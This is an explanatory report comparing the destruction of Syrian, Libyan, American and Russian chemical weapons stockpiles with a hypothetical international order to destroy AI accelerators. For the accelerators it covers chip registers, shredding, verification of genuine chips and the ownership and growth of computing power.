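Assad lost power in December 2024, and Syria's new government let inspectors back in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, indicates how much the old declaration may have left out. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved, and had visited more than 20 since March 2025. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Nineteen of the 26 questions raised since 2014 were still open.

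The work in Syria was difficult even though inspectors were welcome there. The Syrian army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. OPCW staff left the country on 17 March 2026 because of regional security threats and resumed visits only after conditions improved.

Inspectors made their main discovery that May at several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Fenix Insight. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched a type used in two attacks in 2017, and the rockets a type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta.

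Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, lists hexamine and ingredients for sarin among the finds. Investigators had already linked hexamine, a stabiliser, to the government's sarin. Abdulghany argues in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the discovery proved the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. An honest mistake is hard to believe, because the weapons matched those used in attacks and the government had obstructed inspectors for years.

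At the UN Security Council in June, disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the find a "momentous discovery". Britain said it was further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame and had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Syria still had to add the weapons to its declaration before it could destroy them under the treaty, as Nakamitsu explained in the United Nations record of the meeting. By September, Syria had declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026).

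In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual Conference on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and that a team had found more suspected equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). A Syrian minister had told the Conference the day before that his country had destroyed a first chemical "missile" (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). He was probably referring to the same operation.

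The 42 bombs were empty, so they belonged to Category 3 and added nothing to the tonnage of chemicals destroyed. The July 2023 announcement that all declared weapons had been destroyed covered only those declared by then, and Syria declared these bombs three years later.

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to first complete every step the Council demanded, and by late May it had completed none. The Conference had since given the Council more discretion, so the OPCW could restore the rights because Syria was cooperating, even though its declaration was still incomplete.

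Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). But money may become a problem because, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

The OPCW may never get a full account of Syria's chemical weapons, even with a willing government. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). He said Israeli airstrikes, among other things, had made the remaining weapons harder to find.

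## Could the stockpiles have been destroyed faster?

Russia and the United States could probably both have destroyed their stockpiles by about 2012, the last date the treaty allowed. Most of the evidence comes from their own programmes, but two smaller cases help separate technical limits from political ones. Syria gave up nearly all its declared chemicals within about a year, during a civil war, while Libya took ten years to destroy 26 tonnes of mustard agent.

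### How Syria's chemicals left by sea

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, but Russia persuaded Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria submitted its accession to the Convention on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to destroy everything in the first half of 2014, and the UN Security Council endorsed the plan within hours. The US Department of Defense monograph *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*, by Al Mauroni, quotes a former American official who called the deadline "exactly on the borderline of being technically feasible and utterly insane".

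Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 1,230 empty munitions. It declared no sarin, apparently because its army mixed the ingredients, mainly a liquid called DF, just before use.

The first problem was where to destroy Syria's chemicals. Syria said it could not afford a plant, and the United States could not legally pay for one there because it listed Syria as a sponsor of terrorism. A plant in Syria would also have been in a war zone. The United States asked at least seven countries to host the work, including France, Germany and Russia, and none agreed. Albania also refused, in November 2013.

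The remaining option was to destroy Syria's chemical weapons at sea, and American engineers had already developed the equipment. Lopez (2014), in *Army to Destroy Syrian Chemical Weapons Aboard Ship*, reports that officials asked for options in December 2012 and had a prototype neutralisation unit by June 2013. Each unit cost about $5 million. According to Walker (2014), in *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction*, the units reused titanium-lined tanks from the Army's plant at Aberdeen. Workers took six weeks to fit two units into an American cargo ship, the Cape Ray, which sailed on 27 January 2014.

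The ship then waited in Spain until the end of June. Syria had to bring the chemicals from more than 20 sites to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. Syria missed deadlines in December, February and April, and the last shipment left on 23 June. The Arms Control Association's *Last Chemical Arms Materials Leave Syria* reports that Syria and Russia blamed the fighting, while American officials said Syria should have emptied the last site earlier, when the road was safer. The last shipment left six days after many governments criticised the delay at a Council meeting, which suggests that the American officials were at least partly right.

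The Cape Ray loaded its cargo in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro and neutralised it between 7 July and 17 August. *Statement by the OPCW Director-General on the Destruction of Syrian Chemicals* (Üzümcü, 2014) reports that inspectors on board confirmed that no chemicals escaped into the sea. The table combines Üzümcü's figures for the ship with the monograph's figures for the other sites.

| Where | Chemicals | Tonnes |
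|---|---|---|
| Syria | Isopropyl alcohol, another sarin ingredient | 130 |
| Cape Ray | DF | 581 |
| Cape Ray | Mustard | 19.8 |
| Finland | Various precursors | 320 |
| Britain | Various precursors | 187 |
| Texas | Less dangerous precursors | 60 |

By 20 October 2014, about 98 per cent of Syria's declared chemicals were counted as destroyed. That included the Cape Ray's cargo, although plants in Germany and Finland still had to burn some 6,000 tonnes of liquid waste from it, which they finished in June 2015. The last 75 cylinders, which held hydrogen fluoride, were not destroyed until January 2016 because some had deteriorated and the Texas plant needed a new way to treat them, according to OPCW's *Destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2016). The operation covered only what Syria had declared, and inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets there in 2026.

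The monograph cites an estimate of $400 million to $500 million for the total cost, or roughly $300,000 to $380,000 a tonne. Ignoring inflation, that is at least as much per tonne as Russia paid and about a quarter of what the United States paid. Other governments covered most of the cost, although the Convention normally makes the owner pay. By the end of July 2014 they had given or pledged about €51 million to the fund for commercial destruction alone, and Japan was the largest donor, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014).

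### What made the Syrian operation fast

The Cape Ray worked quickly mainly because its chemicals were in bulk. Rob Malone, who had spent 20 years destroying American chemical weapons, told Lopez that separating explosives from agent often "really limits throughput". At its average rate of 14 tonnes a day, the Cape Ray could have neutralised all the agent at Blue Grass in about five weeks. Blue Grass took four years, mainly because its agent was inside 101,764 munitions.

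But Russia had also worked quickly when its agent was easy to reach. In the thirteen months to April 2007 it destroyed about 6,800 tonnes, five times Syria's total. The Syrian operation was more unusual for its short preparation than for its speed. Preparation took 17 months, compared with twenty years at Pueblo, counting from February 2013, when engineers began building the first unit, until the ship began neutralising chemicals. The ship spent several of those months waiting for Syria.

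The engineers could move quickly because the Army had already used the same chemistry at Aberdeen and Pine Bluff. The plants that burned the waste were already operating. The ship worked in international waters, so it needed no permit from its neighbours, although more than 10,000 people protested in Athens, Istanbul and Cyprus.

The Security Council's mandate gave other governments a legal basis for taking Syria's chemical weapons, since the Convention bans countries from transferring such weapons to one another. Participants in OPCW's *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation* (2015) called this legal framework crucial, and one country had offered help only after a formal UN request. But the mandate did not make Syria meet its deadlines. Getting the chemicals out of the country took five and a half months, while neutralising the most dangerous ones took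 six weeks.

Inspectors also adapted, sometimes using remote monitoring and recorded data instead of staying on site throughout, according to Trapp (2015) in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*.

The United States also held most of its agent in bulk, with over 60 per cent in one-ton containers, according to Miller and Larson. The chemistry did not require decades, since two units working at the Cape Ray's pace could have neutralised all of that bulk agent in about three years. That estimate is optimistic, because old mustard hardens, and Aberdeen alone needed about two years for 1,625 US tons. Neutralisation also leaves roughly ten times as much waste as the agent it destroys.

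### Why Libya took so long

Libya joined the Convention in January 2004 and declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard, all in bulk. It also declared about 1,390 tonnes of precursors and several thousand empty bombs, and it destroyed the bombs that March. It did not start destroying the mustard until October 2010. In February 2011, when it had destroyed about 13.5 tonnes, a heating unit at its plant in Ruwagha broke down, according to Horner's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. Protests against Muammar Gaddafi's government began at about the same time and turned into a civil war. A UN embargo then blocked delivery of the replacement part, the Arms Control Association reports.

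After Gaddafi fell, inspectors returned in November 2011 to check whether anyone had taken chemicals from the depot during the war. Later that month the new government declared material at two sites that Gaddafi had not disclosed. On 29 November the Conference of the States Parties extended Libya's deadline to April 2012 (OPCW, *Extension of the Final Deadline for the Destruction by Libya*, 2011). Two days later the Conference adopted rules for countries that would miss that date.

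The newly declared weapons included mustard in shells and bombs, and brought Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes. Canada, Germany and the United States helped restart the plant in early 2013. Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard that May and the munitions on 26 January 2014. Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) lists 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 bomb components in the final batch. Destroying the bulk mustard took well under a year of plant operation in total.

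Libya still had about 850 tonnes of precursors. *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Libya had suggested removing them during the Syrian operation, but other countries thought they posed little threat. That view changed as the fighting came closer. According to the Environmental Peacebuilding Association, Islamic State attacked a checkpoint about 45 miles from the storage tanks in late 2015, and there was another attack a mile from the tanks in May 2016.

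On 16 July 2016 Libya asked other countries to take away its remaining chemicals. The Security Council endorsed a plan six days later, and on 27 August a Danish ship collected the chemicals, more than 500 tonnes, from the port of Misrata. A German state-owned plant finished destroying them in November 2017 (OPCW). Once other governments saw the chemicals as a threat, they removed them within six weeks of Libya's request.

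Libya had a small stockpile but still faced a long delay, because it depended on a single plant and could not get a part for it.

### Would fewer plants have been quicker?

The Convention let Russia and the United States move weapons to a destruction plant within their own borders, but Congress barred the Army from doing so. The safety argument against moving them was that it required extra handling of old munitions and put people along the route at risk. An Army panel said in 1987 that the Army would first have to develop a container that could survive most accidents and monitor itself for leaks. Moving the weapons by air would have taken 1,200 to 1,500 flights for Blue Grass alone. GAO notes that the Army would have needed a permit from the receiving state and possibly from every state on the way. With two regional plants, the rail routes would have crossed 16 states.

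The best evidence that the Army could have managed the risk of transport is that it moved munitions out of West Germany in 1990. Syria's chemicals reached the coast during a war, but they travelled without explosives, so they are weak evidence about moving rockets.

Sending the whole American stockpile to one or two plants would probably not have saved much time. Sending the last two stockpiles to incinerators that had already destroyed their own would have made more sense. Anniston destroyed an average of about 83,000 items a year, including M55 rockets. At that rate, it could have destroyed the Blue Grass weapons in about 15 months and finished around 2013 instead of 2023.

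The benefit for Pueblo is less certain. Tooele destroyed an average of about 880 US tons a year, so by weight it would have needed three years to destroy Pueblo's mustard. But it destroyed an average of only 74,000 items a year, and at that rate Pueblo's 780,000 would have taken more than ten years. Several incinerators would have had to share the work to save much time.

In Russia a central plant at Shchuch'ye would have been slower, since by GAO's estimate it would not have finished until 2027.

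### Would incinerating everything have been quicker?

The United States could almost certainly have destroyed its stockpile faster. In 1994 GAO reported that the most promising alternatives to incineration were more than a decade from operation, but Congress still froze construction at Pueblo and Blue Grass two years later. The Army then expected an incinerator at Blue Grass to finish in June 2005. Three other incinerators finished five or six years after the dates planned for them in 1998. With a similar delay, Blue Grass would have finished in about 2011.

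The Army's incinerators released very little agent, and Mauroni writes that no release ever endangered the public. The safety objection to incineration had been the risk of toxic emissions near people's homes.

Neutralisation did not avoid burning either. Commercial plants burned nearly all the liquid waste from the Cape Ray, and another burned the waste from Blue Grass. People near the depot still benefited, because the waste that left the site was far less toxic than nerve agent, but it is harder to argue that this benefit was worth living beside the rockets for twelve more years.

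### Would earlier money have helped?

More money would have helped Russia most. The fund for destroying Syria's chemicals in commercial plants was about $70 million, more than four times what Russia spent on its entire programme in 2000. Russia began destroying its weapons faster soon after its budget rose.

Russia and its donors could have built the Gorny plant years earlier without risking money on an unsafe or useless plant, because it needed only modest sums and used a simple process. That risk was the argument for waiting. Russian and American scientists were still testing the two-stage method in the 1990s, and the embezzlement at Shchuch'ye shows that donors had reason to be careful.

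Extra money would have helped the United States less in the 1990s, when the Army was mostly waiting for permits. It might have helped at Blue Grass after 2005, when the Pentagon slowed the work to save money.

### How risky was it to wait?

All of these options have to be compared with leaving the weapons in storage. The Army estimated that the weapons would be "reasonably stable" until 2013, but it had limited evidence for this. GAO had questioned an earlier version of the estimate in December 1994. The Army had taken no field samples of M55 propellant since 1989, and its assessment left out leaking munitions, which are more likely to catch fire when workers handle them.

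The Army was more confident about the rockets after reassessing them in 1995. But leaking rockets on Johnston Atoll gave some support to the theory that agent speeds up the breakdown of the chemical that stabilizes the propellant. The Army planned to study this further.

In 1996 the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, worried about the rockets stored in Oregon, asked the Army to take them apart and keep the drained agent in containers. This would have reduced the danger and left bulk agent that was easier to neutralise. But Miller and Larson warn that dismantling the rockets would have been slow, costly and dangerous. The same step later took a long time at Blue Grass.

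### How much of the delay was necessary?

Any answer is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the programmes. The United States finished about sixteen years after the original 2007 deadline. More than eleven of those years came after the incinerators had finished in January 2012, and they resulted mainly from political choices. Congress had stopped incineration at Pueblo and Blue Grass and banned moving the weapons stored there. Both sites also had engineering problems, but these followed from those choices. The other five years had mixed causes, including permit disputes, poor management, accidents and machines that ran slower than expected.

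Russia finished destroying its stockpile ten years late. When it approved its final plan in October 2005, it had already emptied most of the Gorny site, and it took another twelve years to finish. If it had made the same effort from 1997, it would probably have finished around 2010. About seven years of its delay therefore came from infighting and a lack of money. Russia could do little about the lack of money after its 1998 financial crisis, although richer countries could have paid more.

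On these estimates, about two-thirds of the delay in each country had political or financial causes. The rest was probably hard to avoid. Ten years was too short to destroy stockpiles of this size, especially with so much of the agent sealed inside old munitions, but fifteen years was realistic.

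## What would an order to destroy AI accelerators involve?

Breaking an AI chip beyond repair is much easier than destroying a chemical shell. The harder tasks would be deciding which chips to destroy, finding them all and proving that the scrap came from genuine, working chips. One detailed draft agreement from 2025 addresses several of these problems, but it would require governments to gather their chips under supervision rather than destroy them. Unlike a chemical arsenal, the world's stock of AI chips belongs mostly to private companies, and its total computing power more than doubles every year.

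### Why some proposals act on chips

AI accelerators, or AI chips, carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. They are the most important physical input to AI, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

This makes chips easier to control than software. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but a government that wants more chips has to buy or manufacture them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on this difference in the draft agreement they set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people because they think such AI could cause human extinction.

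Their draft limits training, the process that gives an AI system its abilities. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Governments that monitored every larger group of chips could therefore make illegal training very slow.

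But this depends on training methods staying much as they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, about two chips could do after two years what sixteen can do now. The draft also restricts research because better methods make existing chips more capable, whereas chemical weapons do not become more powerful in storage.

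### What the draft agreement requires

Article V contains the main rules on chips, which cover any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place, work together or have a fast connection between them. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

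Each government would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to give a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of the chips, updated at least every 90 days. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of chips, how they connect, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval.

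Owners could keep their large data centres where they are. Smaller groups of chips might have to move, but their owners could go on using them remotely. Most chips would continue to run existing AI services while inspectors monitored them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Factories could keep making chips under supervision, although the agreement's governing council could limit annual production.

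Destruction comes up in the last paragraph of Article V, which deals with chips that are broken, surplus or out of service:

- A chip counts as working until the inspectorate has arranged for someone to certify its destruction.
- Nobody may destroy chips without supervision.
- The work must follow approved methods, and a destruction certificate must go to the inspectorate.
- Salvaging or reselling parts requires the inspectorate's permission.

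Without these rules, an owner could report a chip as broken and keep using it. The rules would cover a lot of equipment, because accelerators typically last only a few years. Inspectors would therefore gain experience supervising destruction even if nobody ordered the whole stock destroyed. But the draft leaves the approved methods to a future annex.

### Why the draft does not order general destruction

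Existing chips lack the security features that would let inspectors check them reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues therefore consider gathering the chips, as their plan proposes, to be the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles".

The argument for destroying the chips is that other countries would have much longer to intervene if a government decided to break the ban. A government that kept its chips could expel the inspectors and start a banned training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a government with no chips and no factories to make them might take a decade or more to build what it needed.

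The argument against destroying accelerators is that people would lose AI services they already use, and governments would be less likely to agree. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong inspections and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough, but they acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

Their plan depends on governments reacting quickly to a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor precedent. Syria submitted an incomplete declaration when it joined, and the other members took more than seven years to suspend any of its rights. The draft would give the United States and China more direct powers to act, but they would still have to be willing to use them.

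Destroying chips would gain little time if the factories stayed open. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That is about a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The estimate of a decade or more assumes that governments would also shut down the supply chain.

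Scher and colleagues cite the Convention as a precedent for Article V, but they refer to its rules on production facilities, not the destruction of stockpiles. States declared 97 of these facilities for inspection and have destroyed most of them. The closest equivalent would be a chip factory, but Article V mainly covers data centres, where companies use chips. Scher and colleagues also note that a precedent shows only that governments can put a measure in place, not that it will work.

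Another treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is closer to a destruction order because it listed by name the warships each navy had to scrap. A chip treaty could list chips by serial number, though the list would be vastly longer.

### Replacing chips or paying for them

Governments could also replace today's chips with ones that inspectors could monitor remotely. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand a capable state. They cite an estimate that producing new chips with these features would take four years, but think engineers could add them to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

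*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more drastic feature, an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks into it. The paper estimates that this feature is one to five years away. It would protect chips in use but would not remove those that companies already have.

If the US government ordered owners to replace or destroy their chips, it might have to compensate them. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays for it, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it could use this power to centralise chips. Owners would keep their chips under that plan but lose them under a destruction order, so they would have a stronger case for payment if the chips were destroyed. Paying them would make the order close to a compulsory buy-back.

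Earlier work on verification focused less on removing chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considered using mechanisms built into chips to check how companies train AI models. Inspectors would confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. Baker recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems had all developed from weaker ones.

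### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The total had tripled during the year.

Growth has since slowed slightly. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since the end of 2025, it is now nearly 50 million H100-equivalents.

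These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage, and its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the true value for a typical estimate could be about 1.5 times higher or lower. The totals exclude smaller manufacturers and include chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit calculations, while the draft agreement uses 16-bit calculations, though this usually makes little difference.

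The number of physical chips is harder to establish. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. With other manufacturers' chips and another year of sales included, the world total is probably in the tens of millions.

Negotiators would have to choose whether to set a treaty's percentage targets by number of chips or by computing power. If the targets were based on the number of chips, a government could scrap its oldest ones first and keep most of its computing power. Targets based on computing power would encourage it to start with the newest. Governments would probably respond to such incentives, as Russia did when it destroyed its large munitions first.

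The declared chemical stockpiles could only shrink, because the Convention banned production. But at the recent rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow by more than a third during the 120 days the draft allows for the first count. Inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory while still looking for old ones.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips end up. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Chinese-language news report on the findings). The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's ownership figures.

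| Measure | Share of AI computing power | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the United States | 72% | Since 2022 |
| Went to the United States | 78% | First half of 2026 |
| Went to China, including its own chips | About 10% | Since 2022 |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 63% | Early 2024 |
| Owned by the same five companies | 71% | End of 2025 |

China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

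The United States and China therefore have about four-fifths of the computing power, much as Russia and the United States had 94 per cent of the declared chemical weapons. But the computing power is split far less evenly. Russia's chemical stockpile was about 1.4 times the size of America's, while the United States has acquired roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries destroyed the same percentage at each stage, the United States could object to giving up roughly seven times as much, and China could object that the United States would keep its seven-to-one advantage until the last stage.

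Ownership is also concentrated. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so inspectors could find most of the stock more easily by starting with the records of a few large companies.

The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Investors or data centre developers may own part of a site, and a company may use its chips as security for a loan. American companies also build data centres abroad. The Russian and American governments owned their chemical stockpiles and kept them in military depots, so each could order their destruction without first settling claims from lenders, tenants and shareholders.

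Small groups of chips would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit is 16, so governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and police powers to enforce it.

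### What would count as destroyed

The Convention's test of irreversibility could be adapted to AI chips by asking whether anyone could restore useful computing power from what was left.

An accelerator has several parts, and breaking one may leave the others usable. The processor is a thin piece of silicon, usually mounted in one package with stacks of fast memory. The package sits on a circuit board, which fits into a server.

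| Action | Could someone reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Switching off the server | Yes, easily |
| Locking the chip with software | Possibly, by finding a way around the lock |
| Breaking only the circuit board | Yes, by moving the intact package to a new board |
| Breaking the processor but not the memory | The processor would be useless, but someone might salvage the memory |
| Shredding the whole package into small pieces | Not in practice |

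The order would need to cover memory, because two or three companies dominate the supply of the type that accelerators use, which gives used parts some value. The draft's ban on unauthorised salvage would do this. Slight damage to the processor might not be enough. Manufacturers routinely switch off faulty sections of a large chip and sell the rest as a working product, so a damaged chip could in principle still have some capacity. Breaking the silicon into pieces prevents this, because nobody can reconnect wiring tens of nanometres wide.

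Companies already shred electronics, but mainly to destroy data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidelines on making stored information unrecoverable, and the National Security Agency requires certain storage devices to be broken into pieces about 2 millimetres across. An H100 processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so shredding it to that size would produce roughly 200 fragments, which should be more than enough to prevent reuse.

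The existing standards would still need adapting. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so under a rule meant only to protect data, an owner could wipe the device and sell it. An arms control rule would have to ensure the chip could never compute again, whether or not it held any data.

Crushing is simpler than shredding, but it could leave some parts intact, so inspectors would need to examine the crushed chips. Shredding is more thorough but makes it hard to tell afterwards what went into the machine. Inspectors would therefore have to identify every chip beforehand.

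### How to prove that the scrap was a working chip

An owner could hand over a fake or broken chip and keep a good one, just as a state could have handed over shells filled with water.

Inspectors could start by checking each chip's serial number against the register and the manufacturer's records. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against someone trying to cheat, presumably because they are easy to copy.

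The paper describes two stronger forms of identification: a secret digital key stored on the chip, and a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. With either one, inspectors could send the chip a random number and use its reply to check that it was the right chip. The paper rates this as highly feasible within one to three years. Chips without a secure identity would need other checks.

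Inspectors would also want to confirm that a chip worked. They could run a standard calculation on it and measure its speed, preferably with their own equipment, because the owner's computers could report false results. They would then have to seal the chip or keep it in sight until it went into the shredder, because the test would prove little if they lost track of it.

Inspectors could not test a dead chip electronically. Under the draft, it would still count as working until its destruction was certified, so the owner would gain nothing by claiming that it had failed. Inspectors would still need to check that it was genuine, perhaps by X-raying it or opening a few packages and comparing them with known examples. Scher and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge what a chip can do from its appearance.

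Testing a random sample would save time but could miss small numbers of fakes. Suppose an owner delivered 100,000 chips and 1 per cent were fake. If inspectors tested 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 0.1 per cent, or 100 chips, were fake, they would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. In that case, the owner might have kept 100 real chips, enough for six groups of 16. Electronic tests do not damage the chips, so inspectors might be able to test every working one, which was not practical with chemical shells.

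In one respect, destruction would be easier to verify than continued use. To monitor a working data centre, inspectors have to learn something about what its chips are computing, and Baker expects users to worry about spying and sabotage. An owner could disconnect a chip and clear its data before handing it over for destruction, so inspectors would not need to see the owner's work. They also would not have to monitor the chip again after it was destroyed.

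### Chips missing from the register

A destruction certificate covers one listed chip and provides no evidence about unlisted ones. The Convention had the same weakness, as Syria's undeclared bombs showed. Baker describes a similar problem in early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

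Chip inspectors would have one advantage, because they could check governments' declarations against sales and customs records. But public estimates are too imprecise to reveal a small shortfall. At the end of 2025, the gap between chips sold and chips in operation was about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 250,000 groups of 16. Delivery and installation delays can explain much of a gap like that. Manufacturers' records of individual chips would be far more useful, if governments could require companies to share them.

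Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of the world stock. The true figure is uncertain, but even a small fraction of these chips would far exceed the draft's limit.

The draft would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites, modelled on the Convention's but easier to block. Article III requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so on that wording either could block an inspection of its own territory.

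## Would destroying AI accelerators take as long and cost as much?

Governments could probably destroy the world's AI accelerators within a year or two of finding them, because most of what slowed the destruction of chemical weapons has no equivalent in a data centre. Shredding the chips would be cheap, but the chips themselves are worth perhaps five to twenty-four times what the United States spent on destroying its chemical weapons. If factories stayed open, new chips would outnumber the destroyed ones almost at once.

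No government has ever ordered its country's AI accelerators destroyed, so most predictions of how long that would take and what it would cost are inferences from the chemical weapons record. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives no timetable or budget for destroying all AI chips.

### Which causes carry over?

| Cause | Effect on the chemical programmes | Does it carry over to chips? |
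|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and explosives | Made each step slow and dangerous | No |
| Purpose-built plants | Took up to 23 years to prepare | No, because ordinary shredders would do |
| Environmental permits | Delayed many American plants | Weakly, through normal waste rules |
| Local consent | Decided where and how the Army worked | Weakly |
| Military obsolescence | Made both governments willing to disarm | No, because governments want more chips |
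| Ownership | Governments owned the weapons | No, because companies own most chips |
| Resale and use value | Close to none | No, because chips earn money every hour |
| Continuing production | The treaty banned it | No, because output is growing fast |
| Civilian uses | None for a loaded shell | No, because most chips have them |
| Dependence on a full declaration | Let Syria hide weapons for years | Yes, in full |

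The differences in the first four rows make chips easier to destroy than chemical weapons. An unplugged accelerator is inert, and a crew could bring a shredder to the data centre. Shredding produces metal dust and electronic waste, so operators would need the kind of licence that recyclers already hold.

Local opposition to data centres might help efforts to destroy accelerators. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 18 American states have restricted the building of data centres or are considering significant restrictions. People who object to a data centre are unlikely to object to removing its accelerators, although a town that relies on the tax it pays might.

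The remaining rows give reasons why destroying chips would be harder. By the 1990s neither Russia nor the United States had much military use for its chemical weapons, and storing them cost money. Chips, by contrast, are in great demand. CoreWeave, a company that rents them out, had a backlog of $104.2 billion in orders in August 2026, according to Gerut. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open across the market until August or September.

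Owners would therefore profit from delay. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts power and space at about $0.40 an hour and assumes that a chip is busy 70 per cent of the time. On those figures, the owners of a million H100s would earn about $1.2 billion from each month of delay. The US Army, by contrast, had to pay guards and staff for every month it was late.

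In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. A government could therefore no longer destroy most accelerators just by ordering its army to do it. It would have to compel companies, which could challenge the order in court.

Most chips also do work that has little to do with the most advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used part of the rest for their own advanced models and for many other purposes. The Convention's test of a chemical's intended use would work badly for chips, because an owner can switch a chip from running a translation service to training a new model without moving it.

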